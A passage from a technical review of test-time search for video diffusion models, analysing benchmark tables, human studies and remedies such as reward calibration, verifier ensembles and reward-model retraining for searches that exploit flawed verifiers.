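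| Best-of-N | 12.84 | 47.62 | 6.59 | 50.53 | 91.31 | 66.28 | 45.86 |
| Particle resampling | 11.00 | 54.29 | 6.59 | 36.67 | 93.17 | 65.55 | 44.55 |
| EvoSearch | 14.92 | 61.54 | 7.69 | 51.37 | 94.63 | 66.75 | 49.48 |

The "dynamic" score measures whether a requested change in colour, size, lightness or material takes place, such as hair turning from black to blonde. Unlike dynamic degree, it does not measure the amount of motion, so a clip in which the hair stays black would fail however much it moves. "Semantic" measures how well a clip follows prompts of at least 150 words, and "composition" covers impossible combinations, such as an owl with the body of a tiger.

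Best-of-N lowered HunyuanVideo's dynamic, semantic and physics scores and reduced its average by 1.72 points. It raised Wan's dynamic score but lowered its semantic and physics scores, and Wan's average rose slightly.

Some of these scores seem to rest on few clips. Every dynamic score is a multiple of 1/91, which suggests 91 pass-or-fail judgements, so the drop from 8.79 to 6.59 amounts to two clips. The physics scores all match fractions with denominators between 35 and 45. For HunyuanVideo, 56.10 is 23/41 and 47.62 is 20/42, a difference of three clips. Changes this small can easily be due to chance.

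The decline in the semantic score, which ranged from 1.2 to 5.1 points, is more convincing because it occurred with all three searches and both generators. The six results are not fully independent, since the three searches for each generator are compared with the same unsearched clips. VideoReward includes a score for text alignment, so a search guided by it should not make clips match their prompts less closely. The search may have raised visual and motion quality while lowering text alignment, because only the combined score decides the winner. VideoReward may also be inaccurate for very long prompts. The table does not give VideoReward's three scores separately, so it is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

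EvoSearch had the highest average with both generators and the smallest decline in the semantic score. With HunyuanVideo it also raised the physics score, to 61.54, while the other two searches lowered it. He, Liang and colleagues attribute these results to the greater variety among EvoSearch's candidates. But EvoSearch's semantic score still fell with both generators, its dynamic score fell with HunyuanVideo, apparently by one clip, and its physics score fell by almost seven points with Wan.

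The gains were also uneven across scores, which the average does not show. With Wan, composition rose by 13.49 points, while the average of the other five scores fell by 0.15 points. The improvement was broader with HunyuanVideo, where the average excluding composition rose by 1.59 points.

### Two verdicts on a small searched model

He, Liang and colleagues claim that EvoSearch makes the smallest Wan model competitive with the 14-billion-parameter one, based on the models' VideoReward scores of −0.15 and −1.24. But VideoReward also guided the small model's search, while the large model's outputs were not selected for high VideoReward scores.

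He, Duan and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they retested EvoSearch for their paper on GEARS. They used 110 VBench prompts with five random seeds each, for 550 clips per method, and gave each search a budget of about 1,000 NFE, the computation needed to generate ten ordinary clips. That is twice what the small model used in EvoSearch's own comparison, so a smaller budget cannot explain the result.

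| Method | VBench total | Quality score | Semantic score | VideoReward, visual | VideoReward, motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 14B, no search | 83.69 | 85.59 | 76.11 | 1.381 | 0.950 |
| Wan 1.3B, no search | 81.92 | 84.71 | 70.76 | 1.374 | 0.955 |
| Video-T1 | 82.94 | 84.90 | 75.08 | 1.446 | 1.122 |
| Beam search | 82.24 | 84.83 | 71.88 | 1.441 | 1.083 |
| EvoSearch | 81.90 | 84.78 | 70.38 | 1.461 | 1.101 |
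| GEARS | 83.75 | 85.53 | 76.61 | 1.473 | 1.106 |

In this table, EvoSearch beat the large model on both VideoReward scores, but its VBench total was 1.79 points lower than the large model's and no better than the small model's without search. Without search, the two models have nearly the same VideoReward scores, although the large one leads by 1.77 points on VBench. Beating the large model on VideoReward is therefore weak evidence of matching its quality.

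Each of the four searches raised VideoReward, the guiding score, by a similar amount, with visual and motion gains adding up to between 0.20 and 0.25. But the change in the VBench total ranged from −0.02 for EvoSearch to +1.83 for GEARS, so VideoReward alone gave almost no indication of which search would do well on the benchmark.

He, Duan and colleagues developed GEARS, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune the competing methods. EvoSearch also did better in some of their other tests, raising the VBench total from 82.07 to 82.61 on five-second clips and from 83.69 to 83.88 with the 14-billion-parameter Wan model. GEARS raised these totals to 83.71 and 84.25. Video-T1, beam search and EvoSearch all slightly lowered VBench's quality score for CogVideoX-2B, while GEARS raised it from 80.97 to 81.66.

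### Did the searched clips move less?

The main comparison lists four of VBench's quality metrics separately: background consistency, subject consistency, motion smoothness and imaging quality. A still clip scores well on all four. Dynamic degree counts towards the total but is not listed separately.

We can use the leaderboard formula to calculate how much of each change in the quality score comes from the four listed metrics. The remainder must come from the three unlisted metrics (flickering, aesthetic quality and dynamic degree) combined.

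| Method, compared with Wan 1.3B | Change in quality score | From the four listed metrics | From the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-T1 | +0.19 | −0.18 | +0.37 |
| Beam search | +0.12 | −0.45 | +0.57 |
| EvoSearch | +0.07 | −0.89 | +0.96 |
| GEARS | +0.82 | +0.83 | −0.01 |

EvoSearch lowered both consistency scores and smoothness, whereas stiller clips would have raised them. If dynamic degree accounts for the whole remainder, it rose by about 12 points. A 6-point rise in aesthetic quality would have the same effect, but that metric rose by only 0.34 in EvoSearch's own experiments with Wan. More motion is therefore the more likely explanation, though more errors between frames could also have lowered consistency.

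For GEARS, the four listed metrics account for the entire gain, and changes in the other three cancel out. A 10-point loss of dynamic degree would have lowered the score by 0.77 points, which a 5-point rise in aesthetic quality could have offset. The figures are consistent with a small loss of motion but make a large one unlikely. None of the four searches shows the pattern that a general drift towards still clips would produce.

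This fits ImagerySearch's tests, where best-of-N and EvoSearch also kept most of the motion. VideoReward's annotators were told to count too little motion as a fault, which may have helped. A consistency metric does not penalize too little motion.

### What viewers preferred

Human viewers can notice faults that every automatic score misses, and their judgments are the main evidence that search does more than inflate the score it optimizes.

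In experiments by Oshima and colleagues, raters preferred beam search to both no search and best-of-64. Each comparison had only three raters, and each set of prompts had only 17 to 30 prompts.

He, Liang and colleagues hired professional annotators to judge clips for 200 prompts from VideoGen-Eval. EvoSearch had higher win rates than best-of-N and particle resampling on visual quality, motion quality, text alignment and overall quality. The prompt set is broader, but all three methods used VideoReward. If following VideoReward made every searched clip worse in the same way, only a comparison with unsearched clips would reveal it.

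He, Duan and colleagues made such a comparison with 20 participants and 20 prompts. Each participant judged one pair of clips per prompt without knowing which method had made which clip, which gave 400 judgements in total. The table groups the judgements by the method compared with GEARS.

| GEARS compared with | Preferred GEARS | Tie | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B, no search | 75 | 11 | 14 |
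| Video-T1 | 68 | 14 | 18 |
| EvoSearch | 85 | 3 | 12 |
| Wan 14B, no search | 68 | 3 | 29 |

Participants clearly preferred GEARS to the same model without search, and its VBench scores, averaged over the five seeds, were higher on 97 of 110 prompts. GEARS also beat the large model in the human study and on 71 of the 110 prompts, so the claim that search lets a small model match a larger one is better supported for GEARS than for EvoSearch.

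GEARS beat EvoSearch by at least as wide a margin as it beat the unsearched model. This suggests that viewers would not have found EvoSearch's clips much better than unsearched ones, even though VideoReward scored them much higher. The evidence is indirect, because no one in this study compared EvoSearch with the unsearched model. It is also imprecise, because each row has only 100 judgements, and the 400 answers in total cover only 20 prompts. Judgements of the same prompt are not independent, so these answers give less precision than 400 independent ones would.

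*LatSearch* also compared searched videos with unsearched ones, and its 30 participants preferred the searched versions. Together, the human studies make it unlikely that search with these verifiers usually makes short clips worse. They are weaker evidence about particular faults, because a viewer can prefer the clearer of two clips overall even if it moves less than the prompt requires.

### Two verifiers that prefer damped motion

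In an experiment, Saini and colleagues isolated a flaw in two verifiers. Their method speeds up search by caching, which means reusing an earlier output of the generator's network at some denoising steps instead of computing a new one. They could make two versions of a clip from each starting noise, one with caching and one without.

Caching reduced motion slightly. Average optical flow fell by 3.1% at the default setting, which roughly doubles generation speed, and by 8.0% at a more aggressive one. ImageReward and VideoScore both scored the cached versions higher. ImageReward scores frames one at a time, so it can hardly detect a loss of motion, but VideoScore uses 24 frames and grades the amount of motion separately.

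At the aggressive setting, VideoScore gave the cached version a higher motion grade in 92% of 50 pairs, by an average of 0.176 on a scale from 1 to 4, even though the optical flow was lower. VideoScore's average over all its grades was also higher for the cached versions, and the gap grew as the shortcut altered the clips more, from 0.036 at the mildest setting to 0.058 at the default and 0.129 at the aggressive one.

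This is strong evidence that a learned motion grade can rise while measured motion falls. It also weakens one reassuring result from the beam-search experiments. VideoScore's motion grade hardly changed there, but the motion itself could still have changed.

The experiment does not show a search exploiting the flaw. It compares two versions of one clip, whereas a search compares clips generated from different starting noises. The motion in those clips can differ in many other ways. Optical flow can also fall because a clip has less jitter, which viewers might welcome. Saini and colleagues avoid the bias in their final output by regenerating the winning clip without caching, but they still use the verifier to select that clip from cached candidates.

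### Hacking, noise and conflicting metrics

A rise in the guiding score with little or no rise in a held-out score is compatible with hacking, but a weak verifier can produce the same pattern without favouring any particular fault. Saini and colleagues compared two verifiers on 467 prompts with eight clips each. Choosing clips by ImageReward captured only 21.2% of the improvement available on VideoScore, so the chosen clips were only slightly better than random ones by that measure. The median correlation between the two verifiers' scores for the same prompt was 0.24. Under the normal-distribution model used by Jiang and colleagues, selection with that correlation would capture 24% of the available improvement, so ordinary disagreement between the verifiers is enough to explain the small gain.

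VideoScore gives similar scores to the candidates in a search. Its scores for the eight clips of one prompt typically had a spread of only 0.083, compared with 0.55 for ImageReward, which uses a different scale. When candidates are almost tied, small scoring errors can determine which clip the search selects.

When candidates tie for the top score, the choice between them is random. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to grade generated images from 1 to 10. At least two images tied for the top grade on over 80% of prompts, and at least 20 tied on about 30%. Picking among them wastes computation but does not push the output towards any fault the tied images don't already have.

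Noise in the verifier shrinks the gain in a held-out score towards zero as the correlation between the two scores weakens, but random errors alone cannot make the held-out score fall on average. If it does fall, either the drop is due to chance or the verifier rewards something that the held-out score penalises. Repeating the test on more prompts can show which. The dynamic and physics declines in EvoSearch's table need such a repeat, since a few clips account for them. The semantic decline looks less like chance.

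A real preference of this kind can still reflect a conflict between legitimate goals. Subject consistency is designed to reward steady clips and dynamic degree to reward lively ones, so a search that raises one at the expense of the other is working as instructed. It becomes verifier hacking when the guiding score is supposed to represent overall quality and the search raises that score by sacrificing an aspect of quality that it undervalues. The still clips that won in the best-of-64 experiment fit this description if the user wanted a good video, but not if the user only wanted consistency.

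In the clearest cases, two measures of the same quality move in opposite directions. This happened under caching with VideoScore's motion grade and optical flow, which both measure movement. For a search, the equivalent evidence would be VideoReward's text-alignment score rising while human ratings of text alignment fall. EvoSearch's semantic decline is close to this, but the separate VideoReward scores are missing, and its annotators compared EvoSearch with other searches.

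General vision-language models also make errors that a search could find. Oshima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between Gemini's ratings and human ratings of generated videos, and 0.51 for GPT-4o. In one of the largest disagreements, Gemini gave 8 out of 10 to a portrait of a woman with missing arms, which people rated 1.2 out of 5. In another, it gave 8 to a picnic scene that people rated 1.5. The prompt for that scene specified the number of people, sandwiches and bottles.

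Oshima and colleagues found no critical failures among these cases and argue that optimising such ratings improves real quality. The correlations support this argument for typical videos. However, a search over many candidates selects for unusually high ratings, so it would favour a portrait without arms that scores 8 over an intact one that scores 7. How often this happens depends on how often the generator makes such errors and how often the judge misses them.

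### Scores as the search grows

The most informative test of hacking would use one verifier, increase the number of candidates, and plot the verifier's score alongside a held-out score. If the verifier were only weak, both scores would rise and level off, with the held-out score lower. If search were hacking the verifier, the held-out score would eventually fall while the verifier's score kept rising.

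Oshima and colleagues come close to this design. As they increased beam search from 1 to 32 candidates per step, the guiding score kept rising, and ratings from Gemini and GPT-4o also improved. The search never used those ratings directly, but Oshima and colleagues had chosen the guiding score's weights to match them, so the ratings are only partly held out.

In *Video-T1*, Liu and colleagues found that VBench total scores levelled off but did not fall as the number of candidates rose to 30, though a total score can hold steady even if the videos lose motion.

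Two image studies give a partial comparison. He, Liang and colleagues guided searches with CLIPScore and found that the aesthetic score, which the search did not use, fell less with EvoSearch than with particle resampling, though it fell with both. Ma and colleagues found the same conflict between the two scores with best-of-N. The comparison of EvoSearch and particle resampling shows that the search method can affect how much a held-out score falls, even when the verifier stays the same.

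Rawal and colleagues also studied images, using Wan and FLUX generators and up to 300 seconds of computation per prompt. They chose images with one model and graded them with separate benchmark metrics, because using the same model for both can reward overfitting to it, a risk they illustrate with example images. Which search looked best also depended on how they measured computation. With Wan 1.3B, a search that scored candidates during denoising did slightly better than best-of-N at an equal number of function evaluations (NFE) but worse at equal running time, which includes verifier calls.

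Experiments that stop at about 30 candidates may also end before the problem becomes serious. In the invented example with a partial bias, the chance of a still clip rises from 34% with 16 candidates to 48% with 64. An increase of that size could be hard to detect in an average over many metrics.

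## Ways to make search harder to fool

When Oshima and colleagues selected clips by a single metric, the clips often had a typical weakness, such as too little motion. Their remedy, reward calibration, combines six metrics and weights them using a stronger judge's ratings.

### Reward calibration

The guiding score is a weighted average of the metric scores rᵢ:

r = Σ wᵢ·rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

To choose the weights, Oshima and colleagues generated 64 videos per prompt and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o to rate each one from 1 to 10. They asked the judge to mark down too much movement in calm scenes and too little in active ones. Each of the six metrics could have a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They tried all 15,625 combinations and kept the one whose weighted average correlated best with the judge's ratings. They did this separately for each set of prompts, and dynamic degree received more weight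 for prompts about vigorous action than for calmer ones.

The table uses invented scores for three clips of a galloping horse to show how much the weight on dynamic degree matters. That weight is either 0.25 or 1, and the other five metrics each have a weight of 0.5.

| Metric | Nearly still clip | Galloping horse | Galloping horse, shaking camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
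| Motion smoothness | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Dynamic degree | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Imaging quality | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Text-video consistency | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| **Result with a weight of 0.25** | 0.679 | 0.663 | 0.645 |
| **Result with a weight of 1** | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.667 |

With the low weight, the nearly still clip scores highest. With the high weight, the ordinary galloping clip scores above the still one, but the clip with the shaking camera scores above both. The galloping clip moves ahead of the still one at a weight of 0.475. Calibration can therefore correct a preference for still clips, but too much weight on motion favors shaky ones. A user also has to know how much motion a new prompt calls for before choosing the weights.

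To test whether the weights carry over to other prompts, Oshima and colleagues searched for videos matching MSR-VTT captions and graded them with VideoScore. With weights fitted to those same captions, the average of VideoScore's five grades rose from 2.40 to 2.53. Weights fitted to prompts with moderate motion, which are similar to the captions, worked as well, with an average of 2.54. Weights fitted to prompts with vigorous motion, which are very different from the captions, lost most of the benefit, with an average of 2.42. The motion grade barely changed, staying between 2.88 and 2.91.

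The weights also carried over between generators. Oshima and colleagues fitted one set of weights to videos from the smallest Wan model, then used it to search with CogVideoX-5B and the largest Wan model. Human raters still preferred beam search to best-of-64.

Calibration also makes far fewer calls to the judge. If the judge scored candidates directly, beam search with 32 candidates at each of 50 steps would need 1,600 ratings per prompt, whereas calibration needs 64 per prompt in the fitting set and none afterwards. At 15 seconds per rating, direct scoring would take 6.7 hours per prompt, and calibration takes 16 minutes per fitting prompt. (The paper gives 102,400 seconds for direct scoring, but 1,600 ratings at 15 seconds each take 24,000 seconds.) The reduction is smaller for best-of-64, which needs only 64 ratings per prompt even with direct scoring.

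### Inheriting the judge's errors

Calibration treats the judge's ratings as correct, so a consistent bias in them affects the weights. For example, GPT-4o's ratings favoured motion more strongly than Gemini's, so the choice of judge changes how much weight the search gives to motion.

Gemini's isolated mistakes affect the calibrated score less, because six weights cannot encode them. For example, Gemini gave a video of a "KEEP OFF THE GRASS" sign 2 out of 10, while people rated the video 4.5 out of 5. None of the six metrics checks spelling, so the calibrated score can hardly reproduce that error. It can still reproduce the metrics' own flaws.

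A search that queries a judge directly can exploit the judge's individual mistakes. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes an image search for a clock showing 4:45, in which the judge, a vision-language model, gave a high score to an image with "4:45" written on the clock face. Adding conditions to the judge's question can close a few such loopholes, but the method becomes unreliable with four or more conditions. The paper's other remedy is to ask several simpler questions and add up the answers. Each question is easier to answer correctly, but an image with one serious failure can still get a high total.

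If a task has exact rules, a program can replace the vision-language model that judges the videos. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model to solve mazes, and the model learned to exploit a vision-language judge. A program that checks the path and gives partial credit for correct moves worked better.

### Verifier ensembles

An ensemble uses several verifiers, so that a clip has to do well on more than one. The three verifiers in *Video-T1* use different scales, so Liu and colleagues average ranks instead of scores:

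H(i) = (1/|M|)·Σ c_v·Rank_v(i)

Here M is the set of verifiers, c_v is the weight of verifier v, and the best clip receives the highest rank number. The search returns the clip with the highest H.

Suppose the three verifiers have equal weights and each ranks four candidates, with 4 as the best rank. A clip that exploits one verifier might get ranks of 4, 1 and 2, for an average of 2.33. It would lose to a clip with ranks of 3, 4 and 3, which averages 3.33. Ranks also prevent one extreme score from deciding the result, but they discard the size of the differences between clips. The last-place clip gets the same rank whether it is slightly worse than the others or completely broken.

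Liu and colleagues report that the ensemble reached higher VBench totals than the single verifiers, but they show the gain only as curves and don't give a number for it. VBench itself scores steady clips higher, so the curves don't show whether the ensemble resists hacking.

*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) compared eight image verifiers with an ensemble of all eight. Each verifier did best on its own metric. The ensemble usually came second on each metric and had the best average rank. The ensemble is a good compromise, but these results don't show whether it improves aspects of quality that the verifiers don't measure, because it was evaluated on many of the metrics it optimised.

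Averaging verifiers' scores reduces only the errors that the verifiers do not share. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1 and that each verifier adds an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging three verifiers raises the correlation with quality from 0.71 to 0.87. If half of each error's variance is common to all three, the correlation rises only to 0.77, and adding more verifiers with the same shared error cannot raise it above 0.82.

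Video verifiers share errors. Saini and colleagues found that ImageReward and VideoScore both preferred clips in which a computational shortcut had reduced motion, so averaging their scores would not remove that preference. *Video-T1*'s ensemble may have a similar problem, because it includes both VideoScore and VisionReward, and VisionReward gives motion very little weight. If the ImagerySearch tests of Video-T1 used this ensemble, it did not prevent a large loss of motion. Measuring optical flow directly would add more protection than another reward model of the same kind.

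More verifiers also take more time. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found that scoring an image with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, took almost as long as generating it, about 800 milliseconds. This matters less for video when the search scores only finished clips, because generating a clip can take more than a minute.

### Limits on selection pressure

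A search can also reduce the damage from a flawed verifier by relying on it less, most simply by generating fewer candidates. With the smallest Wan model, Saini and colleagues found that best-of-8 raised the ImageReward score by 0.752 and best-of-4 raised it by 0.514. Halving the number of candidates kept 68% of the gain and lowered the bound on divergence from the generator by 47%, from 1.20 to 0.64. To use this as a defence, researchers would have to find the number of candidates at which held-out quality peaks. They did not do this in any of the video experiments described here.

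Another option is to pick at random from the top quarter of the candidates. This prevents any kind of clip from becoming more than four times as common as in the generator's output. If 10% of clips are still and the verifier always ranks them first, picking from the top 16 of 64 returns a still clip about 40% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ordinary best-of-64. The average guiding score is also lower, about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.3. None of the video studies discussed here tested this rule.

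Some evidence from video supports random resampling, but in *LatSearch* its advantage over strict selection was small enough to be due to chance. Beam search also kept its video results more varied, though variety does not correct a biased verifier.

A minimum motion score rejects still clips however smooth they are, whereas a weight on motion in the guiding score lets high smoothness offset low motion. When few clips fail, the minimum barely lowers the expected best score. If 10% of 16 candidates are still, about 14 remain, and the expected best score falls from 1.77 to 1.70 standard deviations above the mean.

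A minimum motion requirement is still only a proposal for these searches. The minimum would have to depend on the prompt, since a lighthouse at dusk needs less movement than a horse race. The measurement should also discount camera movement, or a still scene filmed with a shaking camera would pass. Even then, a verifier biased toward calm clips would favour the calmest ones that meet the requirement.

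GEARS filters videos by how well they match the prompt, but it only judges them relative to each other, so four of the six initial videos pass even if all six miss the prompt. He, Duan and colleagues did not test the filter separately from the rest of the method.

### Retraining the verifier

Developers can also retrain a verifier on the kinds of videos that exploit it. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) do this in *CORE*. Their method, CoRe, applies to training rather than search. It updates the generator's weights to raise a reward, and updates the reward model along with them.

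The reward model in CoRe scores noisy latents. It reads features from inside the generator, the smallest Wan 2.1 model, and converts them into a score with a small added network. Each round of training has two stages:

1. The generator stays fixed while the added network takes ten training steps. Each step compares a newly generated latent with latents from two real videos, one that people preferred and one that they liked less.
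2. The reward model stays fixed while the generator takes one step towards a higher score.

The first stage minimises

softplus(s_gen − s_good) + 0.5·softplus(s_poor − s_good), where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

Here s_gen is the score of the generated video, and s_good and s_poor are the scores of the two real ones. The first term trains the reward model to score good real videos above the generator's current output. That term alone could train the model merely to recognise generated videos. The second term also trains it to distinguish better real videos from worse ones.

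The second stage trains the generator with the loss max(0, s_good − s_gen), which is zero once a generated video scores as high as the matching real one. The loss then stops pushing the score higher. It was zero on 44% of the generator's training steps. Two further terms, called anchors, keep the generator's output close to real videos. One continues its original training, and the other keeps the features of generated videos similar to those of preferred real videos.

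Su and colleagues compared CoRe with a fixed reward model and with a version that they retrained without the relative target and the feature anchor.

| Method | Training step | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 68.06 | 96.35 | 67.91 |
| Fixed reward model | 500 | 54.17 | 97.04 | 67.07 |
| Fixed reward model | 1,000 | 27.78 | 97.59 | 64.23 |
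| Retrained, simpler version | 300 | 89.67 | 95.59 | 63.75 |
| Retrained, simpler version | 750 | 19.44 | 97.50 | 62.10 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.72 | 92.89 | 64.40 |

With the fixed model, the average learned reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 and subject consistency improved, but most of the motion disappeared. Retraining alone did not prevent this, since the simpler retrained version also ended with nearly still videos. CoRe kept the motion, and the VBench total rose from 83.96 to 84.92, though subject consistency and imaging quality each fell by 3.5 points.

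The size of CoRe's benefit is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. Its appendix lists two CoRe runs at step 600, with dynamic degrees of 81.9 and 84.7. These correspond to 59 and 61 moving clips out of the 72 in the test, but no whole number of clips out of 72 gives 86.72. The two runs average 81.0 and 81.4 across the six VBench metrics, compared with 84.05 in the main results and 81.4 before training. The appendix therefore supports the claim that CoRe avoids collapse, but not that it improves the average. The paper also gives the fixed model's dynamic degree at step 500 as 67.06 in one table and 68.1 in another.

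The evidence for this approach comes from training, so applying it to search is an inference. Developers could run a search, have people compare its highest-scoring clips with ordinary ones, and retrain the verifier on the results. This should be easier than CoRe's task because a search does not change the generator, so the supply of candidates stays the same. A search also cannot produce the extreme failures of unrestricted training. When Su and colleagues trained against a fixed reward without an anchor, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100. A retrained verifier could still have new flaws, and a later search would favor clips that exploit them.

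Better training labels could remove some of a reward model's flaws before search begins. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image and video generators, explains that inconsistent labels from different annotators can cause a video reward model to learn superficial shortcuts. The survey describes SoliReward, which addresses this problem during the reward model's training.

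### Evaluating searched videos

Any of these remedies could fail unnoticed if the same score is used to guide the search and grade the results. A held-out metric should come from a different model family, because two verifiers built on the same network or trained on the same ratings are likely to share errors. Verifiers from different families can still share errors, so an evaluation also needs to measure expected faults directly. The survey reports that training image models on aesthetic or preference scores tends to produce oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while training on prompt-match scores tends to deform objects.

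For video, researchers should always report dynamic degree, even when a benchmark total includes it. They should also report average optical flow, because dynamic degree measures only whether a clip passes the motion threshold. Both figures are most useful when researchers break them down by how much motion the prompts request.

The GEARS evaluation is a good example of how to run human comparisons. He, Duan and colleagues did not use VBench or human judgements in the search, showed viewers anonymous videos in random order and allowed ties. They also tested several search budgets, though their main results do not list dynamic degree separately.

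A similar study could get more information from the same number of judgements by using more prompts. If judgements of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, 400 judgements of 20 prompts provide about as much information as 83 independent ones, while 400 judgements of 100 prompts provide about as much as 250. Asking viewers separately about motion would reveal cases in which they prefer the sharper clip even though it moves too little. Comparing searched clips with both unsearched clips and best-of-N at equal computation would separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of a particular search method.

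Finally, researchers should report the guiding score, a held-out score and the amount of motion at several budgets. For best-of-N, one set of candidates is enough. Saini and colleagues generated eight clips per prompt and averaged their results over every possible subset of a given size. With M clips ranked from lowest to highest guiding score, the clip at rank k wins in this share of all subsets of size N:

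C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each clip's held-out score by its share and adding the results gives the expected held-out score for best-of-N. The same calculation gives the expected optical flow. Generating 64 clips for each of 100 prompts with the smallest Wan model would take about 121 GPU-hours, and those clips are enough to calculate the results for every budget up to 64. The estimates are least reliable near 64, where few distinct subsets remain. If the held-out score or the amount of motion starts to fall at 16 candidates while the guiding score is still rising, a search with that verifier should use fewer than 16.
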